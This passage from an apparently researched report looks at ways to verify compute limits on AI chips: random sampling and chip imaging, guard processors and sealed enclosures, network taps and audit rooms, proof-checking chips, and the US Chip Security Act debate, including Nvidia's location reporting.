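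Designers can sometimes make a violation that would require tampering with only one chip require tampering with many. Petrie's licence block, which holds no secret key, already forces an owner to alter every chip separately, and rejecting duplicate attestation keys would have a similar effect. Protecting the data in a cluster is harder, because the accelerators must process it unencrypted.

### Keeping the sample honest

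The sample sizes above are valid only if the owner cannot influence which chips the inspectors receive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a procedure in which inspectors name a random set of serial numbers from the facility's declared list, and the operator gives them access to those chips. To prevent later changes to the list, the owner could publish a hash of it first. Each side would then choose a secret random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number once both hashes are public. The two numbers together would determine the selection, so neither side could steer it alone.

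Even then, the owner could claim that a selected chip had just broken or left the building. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 299 contains about three of them on average, so three such false claims could be enough to hide the alterations. Inspectors could insist on receiving the broken chip, and count any chip the owner cannot produce as a suspected violation. Baker also suggests requiring facilities to hold each chip for a minimum time before shipping it on.

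An owner might also hand inspectors a clean chip with the serial number of an altered one. Shavit notes that makers often burn the serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically and electronically, but an owner who can alter a chip may also be able to copy the number. Harack and colleagues mention a cheap alternative in which inspectors stick glitter on each chip and photograph the pattern. If they do this before the chip reaches its owner, a substitute will not match the photograph.

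Custody of the chips matters from the moment inspectors select them. Shavit would let owners who do not want inspectors in their data centers send the selected chips to a neutral site. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it gives the owner time to swap chips unless someone the inspectors trust watches their removal and transport. The owner also needs protection, because a dishonest inspector could alter a chip on the way to the laboratory. The laboratory destroys the chip as it examines it, so both sides should receive the images of every layer. Without them, nobody could settle a dispute about what the chip contained.

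### Chips that are not on the list

A random sample drawn from a register gives no information about chips missing from it. Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owner, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or finer, so counting new chips looks feasible. Baker describes ways to check a factory's count against its purchases of materials, instruments on its machines and its outgoing shipments. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together.

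Chips already sold are harder to account for. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone. If 1% of them were missing from the register, 37,600 chips would be unrecorded. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year.

### When the inspection happens

A sample also shows the state of the chips only on the day inspectors take it. An owner could wait for a clean result and then start altering chips, so inspections have to continue. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors who test 100 random chips a month have a 63% chance of finding an altered one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. An owner who needs the altered chips for only a few weeks could still finish before inspectors find one.

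Inspectors can choose chips at the factory or in the data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting some chips partway through production. Wires do not yet cover the transistors at that stage, so a laboratory could photograph them without delayering. But the photographs would not show layers added later or anything the owner did after delivery. Chips taken from the data center show what both the factory and the owner did, but the laboratory must fully delayer them.

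### What shared masks guarantee

A factory uses the same set of masks for thousands of wafers. For a chip as large as the H100, each exposure prints one die, so a Trojan in the mask appears in every die made with it. In the formula, *f* is therefore 1, and examining one chip is enough if the laboratory can see the Trojan. If the laboratory has an independent 50% chance of seeing it on each chip, examining five chips gives a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

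Shared masks therefore make factory sabotage much easier to find than Harack and colleagues' warning about identical chips might suggest. But the chips could still differ, because a dishonest factory could make a second version of one mask and use it for some of the wafers. A change to a single layer of wiring needs only one extra mask. Factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, and a wafer holds about 60 dies of the H100's size, so one altered lot would contain about 1,500 altered chips. In a run of 150,000 chips, that is 1%, and inspectors would again need a sample of 299.

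Production records could reduce the number of chips inspectors need to sample. If they knew each chip's lot and the factory had used one set of masks per lot, they could take one chip from each of the 100 lots and be certain to include an altered one. A factory that switched masks for a single wafer would defeat this plan, so inspectors would need cameras or records showing which masks the machines used. They would also have to start again whenever the maker revised the design or moved production to another factory.

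Smaller chips need more care, because one mask can hold many copies and a saboteur might alter only one of them. If a mask holds four copies, inspectors should examine a chip from each of the four positions.

Some differences between chips do not come from the masks. The factory writes keys and serial numbers into each chip individually, and it can vary the doping strength from wafer to wafer. A packaging company can add an extra die, and an owner with an ion beam can cut a wire. A clean chip is therefore no evidence against any of these differences in other chips made from the same masks.

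### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has long used sampling to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors sort containers into groups of similar items. As *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains, the aim is to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" from a group with a required probability. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The standard approximation for the sample size is

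$$n\approx N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number a cheat must tamper with to collect one significant quantity, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each. A cheat has to empty eight, and inspectors must check 313 to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. With 100,000 chips, 1,000 of them altered, the same formula gives about 300.

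A cheat could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 37 containers, but they would need measurements precise enough to show that a tenth of the material is missing. The IAEA therefore plans for different sizes of defect, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers sampling that combines several measurement methods. Chip inspectors face a similar problem, because an owner could disable the operation counter on 1% of the chips or make every counter miss 1% of operations. Inspectors could read the logs of thousands of chips, test the counters on some of them and delayer a few hundred.

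Safeguards researchers also test the assumptions behind their formulas. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and American laboratories, describes a simulation that uses typical inspection data to estimate the detection probabilities inspections achieve. Governments could run similar simulations for chips before agreeing on a sample size.

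The record of nuclear safeguards is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well sampling detects cheating. Baker found no sign that any country had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspections may have deterred such attempts, but they have rarely had a large diversion to find. The serious failures involved secret facilities that were never on the IAEA's list. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four countries. In three it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. This suggests that an incomplete chip register is a greater danger than a sample that is slightly too small.

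Chips also differ from plutonium in ways that favour the cheat. Inspectors can usually weigh a container of plutonium or measure its radiation without damaging the material, but a full check of a chip destroys it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to enlarge their samples over time. Removing plutonium from a container also leaves less inside, but an owner can copy a key without removing the original from the chip.

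## Design studies that move the check outside the accelerator

Imaging and sampling both aim to show that accelerators match their design. Some researchers would rather build a system that works even if the accelerators don't match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building processors two rival states could both trust should be a low priority for the field. Harack and colleagues also favour equipment outside the accelerator, partly because engineers might design and install it within months.

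In these designs, simpler equipment controls what reaches the accelerator, records what leaves it and repeats some of its work. The verifier then has to trust that equipment, which can't detect everything either.

### A guard on the data path

Petrie and Aarne recommend an interlock to give flexHEG's guard processor control of the accelerator's data. An interlock is a component that all data and instructions must pass through when entering or leaving the accelerator.

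The closer the interlock is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne would start farthest from the accelerator, with the network interface card that links a server to the rest of the data center. Operators can replace this card, and Amazon already uses its own cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

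The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, the owner declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guard processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends it only to the guards of approved recipients. Any other accelerator that receives the data cannot decrypt it. This would enforce a cluster limit without relying on the accelerators, as long as no unguarded link connects them.

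Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption as a share of the H100's own computing power. They assume about 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate a byte, and an H100 performs 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. For traffic to the wider network, the share is

$$\frac{128\times10^{9}\times75}{1.98\times10^{15}}\approx0.5\%$$

The same calculation gives about 3% for traffic between neighbouring GPUs and 11% for memory traffic.

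The guards could also add up the computing that went into a model. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. B reports 3,000 operations, and if A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, which counts A's 2,000 twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guard keep a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed, and change an entry only when a higher figure arrives. A's log then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

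An owner might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as "new data". To prevent this, the guards could refuse large files unless an auditor had inspected them or recorded their hashes at least three months earlier. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, a model that needed 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs with nine three-month delays between them, which add up to more than two years.

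However, this log is accurate only if each guard has an accurate figure for its own accelerator, and the guard can't get that figure from network traffic. It would have to read the accelerator's counters, examine the programs sent to it or estimate the figure from its power use. Rechecking a sample of calculations has a similar weakness, because the guard needs intermediate values from the accelerator's memory. A guard on the network card has to request them through other components, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might falsify the replies.

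Traffic that stays inside a rack also doesn't pass through a network card. In Nvidia's NVL72, 72 Blackwell GPUs exchange data over their own links, and the network cards carry traffic to other racks. At 40% of its peak speed, one rack could perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, roughly seven times as many as GPT-3's training took. If a model were trained on a single rack, the interlock would record the training data going in and the model coming out, but not the computation in between.

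### Sealing the guard and the accelerator together

Without an enclosure, an owner could connect a cable that bypasses the guard. A tamper-evident enclosure only leaves evidence of tampering for inspectors, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts to it.

The enclosure can detect an intrusion by measuring the resistance or capacitance of a fine conductive mesh embedded in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the measurement. The enclosure can then erase its keys or disable the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it. The enclosure needs a battery so that an attacker cannot switch off the sensors first.

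Small security devices already use enclosures like this. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. They knew of no publicly reported break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the products would withstand an attack by a government.

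An AI accelerator is harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid must pass through the enclosure's walls without leaving a path for a probe. Hardware also fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about two interruptions in the same period. A restart would fix some of them, but others would require a technician to open the enclosure, which gives a dishonest owner a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep running after a few failures.

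### Older circuits and programmable chips

Moving the check to a separate chip helps only if that chip is easier to trust. It could be made with an older manufacturing process, because the laboratory in the red-team test missed changes only on the chip with the finest features. Such a chip might cost a few dollars, so inspectors could afford to destroy hundreds. Harack and colleagues also suggest that rival states could make the checking chips together in an older factory, where there are fewer trade secrets to protect.

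Older circuits are slower, but designers can partly make up for this by using more of them. An encryption circuit that processes 16 bytes per clock tick at 200 million ticks per second handles 3.2 gigabytes per second. A fast network card carries 100 gigabytes per second, so keeping up with it would take about 32 such circuits. The optical receivers are a greater obstacle. Cankaya points out that a network tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and securing such a processor's supply chain takes years even for one government.

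Another option is a reconfigurable chip (FPGA). The parties can publish the configuration and check it against the design. The chip consists largely of repeated blocks, which makes irregularities easier to spot in photographs. The factory also does not know where each part of the circuit will go. For example, if a licence comparison uses 100 of an FPGA's 100,000 logic cells, and the parties choose its position at random after delivery, the comparison would have only a 0.1% chance of including a given cell that contains a Trojan.

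This protection does not cover the fixed parts of an FPGA, such as its input pins and the circuit that loads the configuration. A saboteur could alter that circuit so that it changes the licence comparison wherever the comparison is placed. The verifier would still need to inspect the fixed parts and check the software that turned the design into a configuration.

### Three makers and a vote

With Petrie and Aarne's guard processors from three makers, the accelerator would run if at least two approved. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three votes, the rule is

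$$\text{permit}=(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)\vee(a\wedge c)$$

The circuit that counts the votes can be built from five simple gates, so it is easy to inspect. Inspectors must check it, because anyone who controls it can ignore the votes.

Suppose each processor has an independent 1% chance of approving a run that it should refuse. With *p* = 0.01, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx0.03\%$$

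The parties could require one vote or three instead. The table assumes that each processor also has an independent 1% chance of refusing a run it should approve.

| Votes needed to run | Makers who can together approve a forbidden run | Makers who can together block a permitted run | Chance of wrong approval | Chance of wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
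| Three | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |

The two-vote rule protects against one dishonest maker but not against two who collude. This is awkward for rival governments, since two of the three makers may be in allied countries. Requiring all three votes would protect each side from false approvals, but it would also let either side shut down the other's accelerators. If the system only has to detect violations, a disagreement can trigger an investigation while the accelerator keeps running.

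A shared flaw weakens every version of the rule. If there is a probability *q* that all three processors have the same flaw, the chance of wrong approval under the two-vote rule becomes

$$q+(1-q)\,(3p^2-2p^3)$$

With *q* at only 0.1%, the total rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, and most of it comes from the shared flaw. Separate makers can easily share a flaw, because they may license the same processor core, use the same design tools or send their chips to the same factory. All three makers would work from the same specification, so a mistake in it, such as the one that allowed the overflowing counter, could affect every vote.

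An experiment published in 1986 suggests that separately written programs do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to programmers at two universities, who wrote 27 versions separately. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent faults would explain.

Voting does not protect secrets either. If all three processors hold the same key or handle the same confidential data, one dishonest maker can leak it.

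### Cankaya's system, in which each side trusts only its own chips

Cankaya's proposal avoids any digital chip that both sides must trust. Each side relies on its own small devices and uses them to check the other's. The two sides jointly inspect only simple physical parts, such as enclosures and splitters that copy the light from one glass fibre into two.

For ordinary use of a finished model, the accelerators sit in pods of a few hundred, which communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The verifier's network taps copy the traffic on these cables, hash it and send the hashes out. Network taps are already common. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya's taps would run on FPGAs with fixed logic and no software, which would leave attackers little to exploit.

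A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything a tap sends, so it can check that the tap does not leak business secrets. The owner also has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. A tap designed to leak data could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. To remove any hidden message, the owner converts the signal to electricity and back into new pulses. Another splitter returns a copy of the new pulses to the verifier's device, which checks that the owner did not change the hashes.

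Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to an isolated audit room. There, computers from the owner, the verifier and a third party each rerun the recorded work and check it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if their results match. If the owner cannot produce data that matches a hash, the owner fails the check. Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme that runs the checks in a neutral data center, but Cankaya would keep confidential data, even encrypted data, at the owner's site.

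Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which the verifier may not trust either. The verifier's small trusted computer therefore gives the fast accelerator the inputs but not the output that the owner claimed, so an accelerator rigged to confirm the owner's claims would have no answer to copy. But if the owner's accelerators and the verifier's contain the same Trojan, both could produce the same wrong answer, and the comparison would pass.

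Accelerators from another maker would reduce that danger, but different chips can give slightly different results because they add and round numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The auditors need exact matches because an owner could hide a message in any differences they tolerate.

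Cankaya proposes that the owner record the details that determine the order of additions, such as the type of accelerator, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. An emulator can then repeat the arithmetic on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but describes the emulator as a proof of concept, not optimised for speed.

### Work that never appears in the record

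A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but the accelerators may have done other work too. Cankaya would compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. A large gap could mean either hidden work or idle machines.

The verifier could also test whether memory holds undeclared data. It would fill the memory with random numbers, then ask for some of them back at short notice. Memory in the same server responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the numbers from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late reply suggests that the owner moved them to make room for something else. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments on wiping memory this way. Cankaya called the experiments early-stage and knew of no demonstration that a network probe could tell one server's memory from another's.

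Hidden work is of little use unless its results can leave the pod. An owner might send them out as radio signals or as small changes in a power line's current. Cankaya thinks using shielding and jamming to limit these channels to less than a kilobit per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but the channel could still carry about 20 words of text per second, enough for somebody outside to read a forbidden model's answers.

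The audit room needs even tighter protection, because the verifier's own computers handle the owner's secrets there. The verifier could signal a single bit by deliberately causing an error, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. But the room is small, perhaps three racks, and easier to guard than a whole data center.

Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use because a large training run spreads over many pods, which exchange far more data than the taps on the outer cables would carry. The verifier would have to put the whole cluster inside one perimeter or install taps on much faster links.

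Cankaya's system therefore depends heavily on guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling. This trade-off is reasonable because people can inspect a cable far more easily than a 4-nanometre transistor. But the system can't verify accelerators remotely, and nobody has yet tested the whole design against an attacker. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

### Letting a slow chip check a fast one

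Some answers are much easier to check than to compute, so checking them doesn't always require rerunning the work. "Verifiable ASICs" use this idea with a pair of ASICs, which are chips built for one purpose. A fast ASIC from an untrusted factory does the calculation and produces a proof that the answer is right, and a slow ASIC from a trusted factory checks the proof.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, shows how a check can be cheaper than the calculation. Suppose the fast chip claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. After the chip has committed to *C*, the checker picks a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and tests whether

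$$A(Br)=Cr$$

Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in 1977. Standard multiplication of the matrices takes *n*<sup>3</sup> small multiplications, while the test takes only 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. For *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion. If the checker uses exact whole-number arithmetic and picks each entry of *r* at random from 2<sup>32</sup> values, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in four billion chance of passing. But accelerators usually round their results, so the checker would have to tolerate small differences or make the chip use exact arithmetic.

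Riad Wahby and colleagues proposed verifiable ASICs in 2016 and designed a system called Zebra, which can check longer calculations. They assumed a trusted chip with 350-nanometre features, a generation from the 1990s, and an untrusted chip with 7-nanometre features. For some calculations, the two chips together performed at least as well as the trusted chip alone. That chip is very slow by modern standards, so matching it is a modest result. The figures came from circuit designs and simulations, not finished chips, and left out some preparatory work. The evaluation of a 2017 successor, Giraffe, included that work and showed a net benefit when a job consisted of at least several tens of identical parts.

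TrustGuard, which researchers at Princeton published in 2019, has the slow chip repeat arithmetic instead of checking proofs. An untrusted processor sends a record of its steps to a small "sentry", which redoes the arithmetic before it lets any output leave the computer. The sentry can be simple because the untrusted processor has already worked out the order of the steps and fetched the data. In simulations, the slowdown was less than 15%. According to Cankaya, the team built a prototype sentry on an FPGA from 3,543 lines of hardware code. But the sentry checked an ordinary processor, which does far less arithmetic per second than an AI accelerator.

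A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. The verifier's computers would then never have to handle the owner's secrets, so Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible replacement for the audit room. But proofs for whole language models are still slow to produce. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At half the A100's peak speed, the calculation itself would take about a third of a second, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long.

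Sampling makes the computation needed for these proofs more manageable. By Cankaya's figures, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the recorded requests were false, even in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. Cankaya expects each proof to take only ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. This extrapolation looks optimistic, because a proof has to account for every parameter the calculation uses. zkLLM also works with whole numbers, so its results do not exactly match an accelerator's rounded results.

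### How the options compare with a check on the chip

| Option | What the verifier must trust | Performance cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence block or guard on the accelerator | The accelerator's layout and factory | About 0.5% of the transistors for Petrie's licence blocks | Design; 4 to 8 years to replace most older chips at the frontier |
| flexHEG on the network card | The guard, the enclosure and some data from the accelerator | About 0.5% of an H100's computing power for encryption | Design; 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly |
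| Three guards with a two-vote rule | At least two makers, the shared specification and the vote counter | Three guards instead of one | Common in aircraft, mainly against accidental faults |
| Cankaya's taps and audit room | Its own chips, the optical parts, the enclosures and the guards | Aims for under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Working draft; some parts on sale |
| Proofs checked by a trusted chip | The checking chip and the mathematics of the proof | About 2,400 times the original work for each zkLLM proof | Research software and simulated chips |

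For the two flexHEG versions, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers will need one to four years to add a guard to all leading designs, and that older accelerators will stay useful for frontier work for roughly another three or four years.

That delay is the main argument against putting the guard on the accelerator, which is otherwise a better place for it. A guard there can read the accelerator's memory and instructions directly, so the owner has fewer chances to falsify the data on the way. Changing a signal inside the chip takes tools such as an ion beam, whereas changing one between two components may take only a wire. The factory would also print the guard with the same masks as the accelerator. If another company added the guard later, someone could more easily divert some of the accelerators first.

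Harack and colleagues suggest using both kinds of check at once. The accelerator's existing confidential computing features would produce one record of its work and the network equipment would produce another, each with its own root of trust. An owner would have to falsify both records consistently, which is harder than falsifying one.

The difference matters most if a country openly abandons an agreement. It could expel the inspectors, unplug the taps and use its accelerators at full speed the same day. A tamper-responsive enclosure might destroy some of them, but only if it worked against a government with time to study it. Licence blocks built throughout the accelerator would remain in place, and the country would have to defeat them chip by chip.

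## What experts, chip makers and governments judge feasible

The timetables in these design studies are informed judgments, because nobody has built the complete systems. Such judgments are weaker evidence than a proof or a laboratory test, and many of the people who make them stand to gain from a particular answer.

### What the specialists' judgments rest on

Baker and colleagues based their RAND study on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They released it as a working paper, before formal peer review, to invite comments. Eighteen interviews can identify specialists' concerns but can't establish how common each concern is.

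Security experts often favoured separate security modules, although one of them reported that researchers had broken existing modules. Only outside testing, not expert opinion, could measure what it would cost to break a module built for an AI accelerator, so Baker and colleagues list attack exercises among the field's needs. Companies or intelligence agencies could run these exercises, or the US standards agency NIST could hold a contest.

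They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. But they expect that owners could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. They outlined a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but this does not show that the answers work together in a machine.

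Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms using publications dated 2022 to 2026, without interviews or experiments. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is "speculative" if it is only a concept. Where publications disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Because the ratings rely on published work, they would miss a prototype that a chip maker had kept secret.

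The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature. Some of the mature ones have been shown to work only with honest owners. For example, software that classifies jobs in a data center has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari found no systematic test against owners who disguise their jobs.

The literature has only partly addressed how passing all of an accelerator's data through a guard processor would affect performance, though Ansari describes the question as unaddressed. Petrie and Aarne estimated by calculation how much computing power the guard's encryption would take, but a working guard might also delay the data.

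### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than tamper-proof. The argument has some force because tamper evidence is a more modest engineering goal. No one has shown that a chip can resist a government that owns it and has years to attack it, and regulators who wait for such a chip may never get one.

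However, a seal helps only against attacks that disturb it. The TEE.fail equipment sat between a CPU and its memory, and an owner could remove it before an inspection. A seal on the accelerator alone would not reveal this attack, so inspectors would have to seal the whole server or watch it. A seal also does not deter an owner who no longer fears exposure.

### How long built-in hardware would take

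Petrie and Aarne estimate how long the engineering would take and how long older accelerators would remain useful. Together, their estimates imply that chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier work. Ansari uses an estimate that Aarne published with other colleagues, of 18 months to four years of development and then four years of deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two ranges are similar but not independent, because Aarne helped produce both.

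It is too early to check either estimate. Even the shortest period, counted from the flexHEG study's publication in 2025, runs to about the end of 2028. The count should start later, when chip makers begin the work, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as lacking a prototype. The longest estimate would also rise from about eight years to ten if companies kept older chips in frontier work for six years instead of four.

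A few companies now dominate the manufacture of advanced chips, which makes it possible to require a feature in nearly all of them. Ansari warns that governments could lose this opportunity if rival manufacturers catch up before the hardware is ready.

### Nvidia, China and hidden functions

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that such functions would give hackers a way in, and that no secret backdoor could be good.

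Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives the week before over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. At the same time, American legislators wanted a law requiring chips to report their location.

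Nvidia's argument against secret backdoors is sound, but it does not apply to a licence block with a published design. Its warning about new weaknesses does apply to published features, because anyone who can interrupt the delivery of Petrie's licences can stop the chips. Baker and colleagues share part of this concern. They advise caution about verification features that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

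The Chinese regulators cannot rely on a denial, since a company that had hidden a function in its chips would also deny it. Nor could an American regulator rely on a promise from Nvidia that a licence block worked. The buyer needs evidence that the circuit has no functions outside its specification, and the regulator needs evidence that all the specified functions work. Both could use the same published source code, equivalence checks and inspected chips.

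This is the best argument for open designs, but an open security block would answer only part of China's question, because a tracking function could be anywhere on the chip. Baker and colleagues list open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection as work still to be done, and list persuading leading chip makers to adopt them as a separate task.

### Can chips show where they are?

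Location checks have produced the most public disagreement about feasibility. The physics is not in doubt. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply *t* milliseconds later. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

$$d\;\leq\;\frac{300\,t}{2}$$

If the signing key is still inside the chip, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can delay replies from chips in permitted locations, so the maker needs enough servers nearby and a rule for chips that reply late.

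The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations replied that the technology first needs to be validated at global scale. The group calls this a Catch-22, because a global trial requires the deployment that the associations oppose. A staged trial would avoid this problem, since chip makers could start with a few thousand chips and invite attackers to falsify the chips' locations.

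Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent technical experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Their agreement carries more weight than Foster's claim because he has a bill to promote.

Companies on both sides of a US bill to prevent AI chip smuggling have money at stake. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals. They acknowledged that they would benefit as developers of location technology, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. Opponents, including the trade group to which Nvidia and AMD belong, fear that the bill will reduce exports.

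Nvidia has since settled part of the argument by making its Fleet Intelligence product mandatory for foreign neoclouds. It presented the product in May as a way to monitor and optimise large numbers of GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). It announced the requirement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to face closed questioning in the House of Representatives. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would establish a chip's location during an audit.

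This supports Foster's view that makers could offer location reports quickly, but is not evidence that the reports can stop smuggling. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. While installation was still optional, Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control. Now that some customers must install it, a chip that stops reporting could prompt an inspection, provided somebody knows which chips should be reporting. TechRadar puts the number of GPUs covered at more than 100,000, a small share of the millions Nvidia has shipped.

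The reports also depend on Nvidia. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the software checks firmware against Nvidia's root certificates and uses Nvidia's attestation service. The agent's code is open source, but that does not let customers check the circuits that produce its data. According to TecnoAndroid, the cryptographic attestation covers only the Blackwell and Rubin generations, so Hopper chips such as the H100 lack it.

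### What American law would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the approved version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let existing business practices count as security mechanisms. It also let the commerce secretary waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

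The text filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted, and the requirement must take effect within a year of enactment. Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December, and the bill then entered the annual defence package with minimal changes. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

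"Reliable" could be read strictly or loosely. Because the June text accepts a company's periodic confirmations, a chip maker could meet the definition without showing anyone the chip's circuitry. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require and could ask for published designs or independent tests, but none of the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) obliges it to.

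Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, makes two useful criticisms of the March text. It allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Its timetable is also slow. An assessment of stronger mechanisms is due two years after enactment, and the secretary then has up to two more years to require them but need not do so. If the bill becomes law this December on those terms, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

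The bill would require reports of failed checks and suspected tampering, which would give the government some data on how often the mechanisms fail. But the reports would leave out the most important failures, because when an owner has spoofed a mechanism, its output looks normal.

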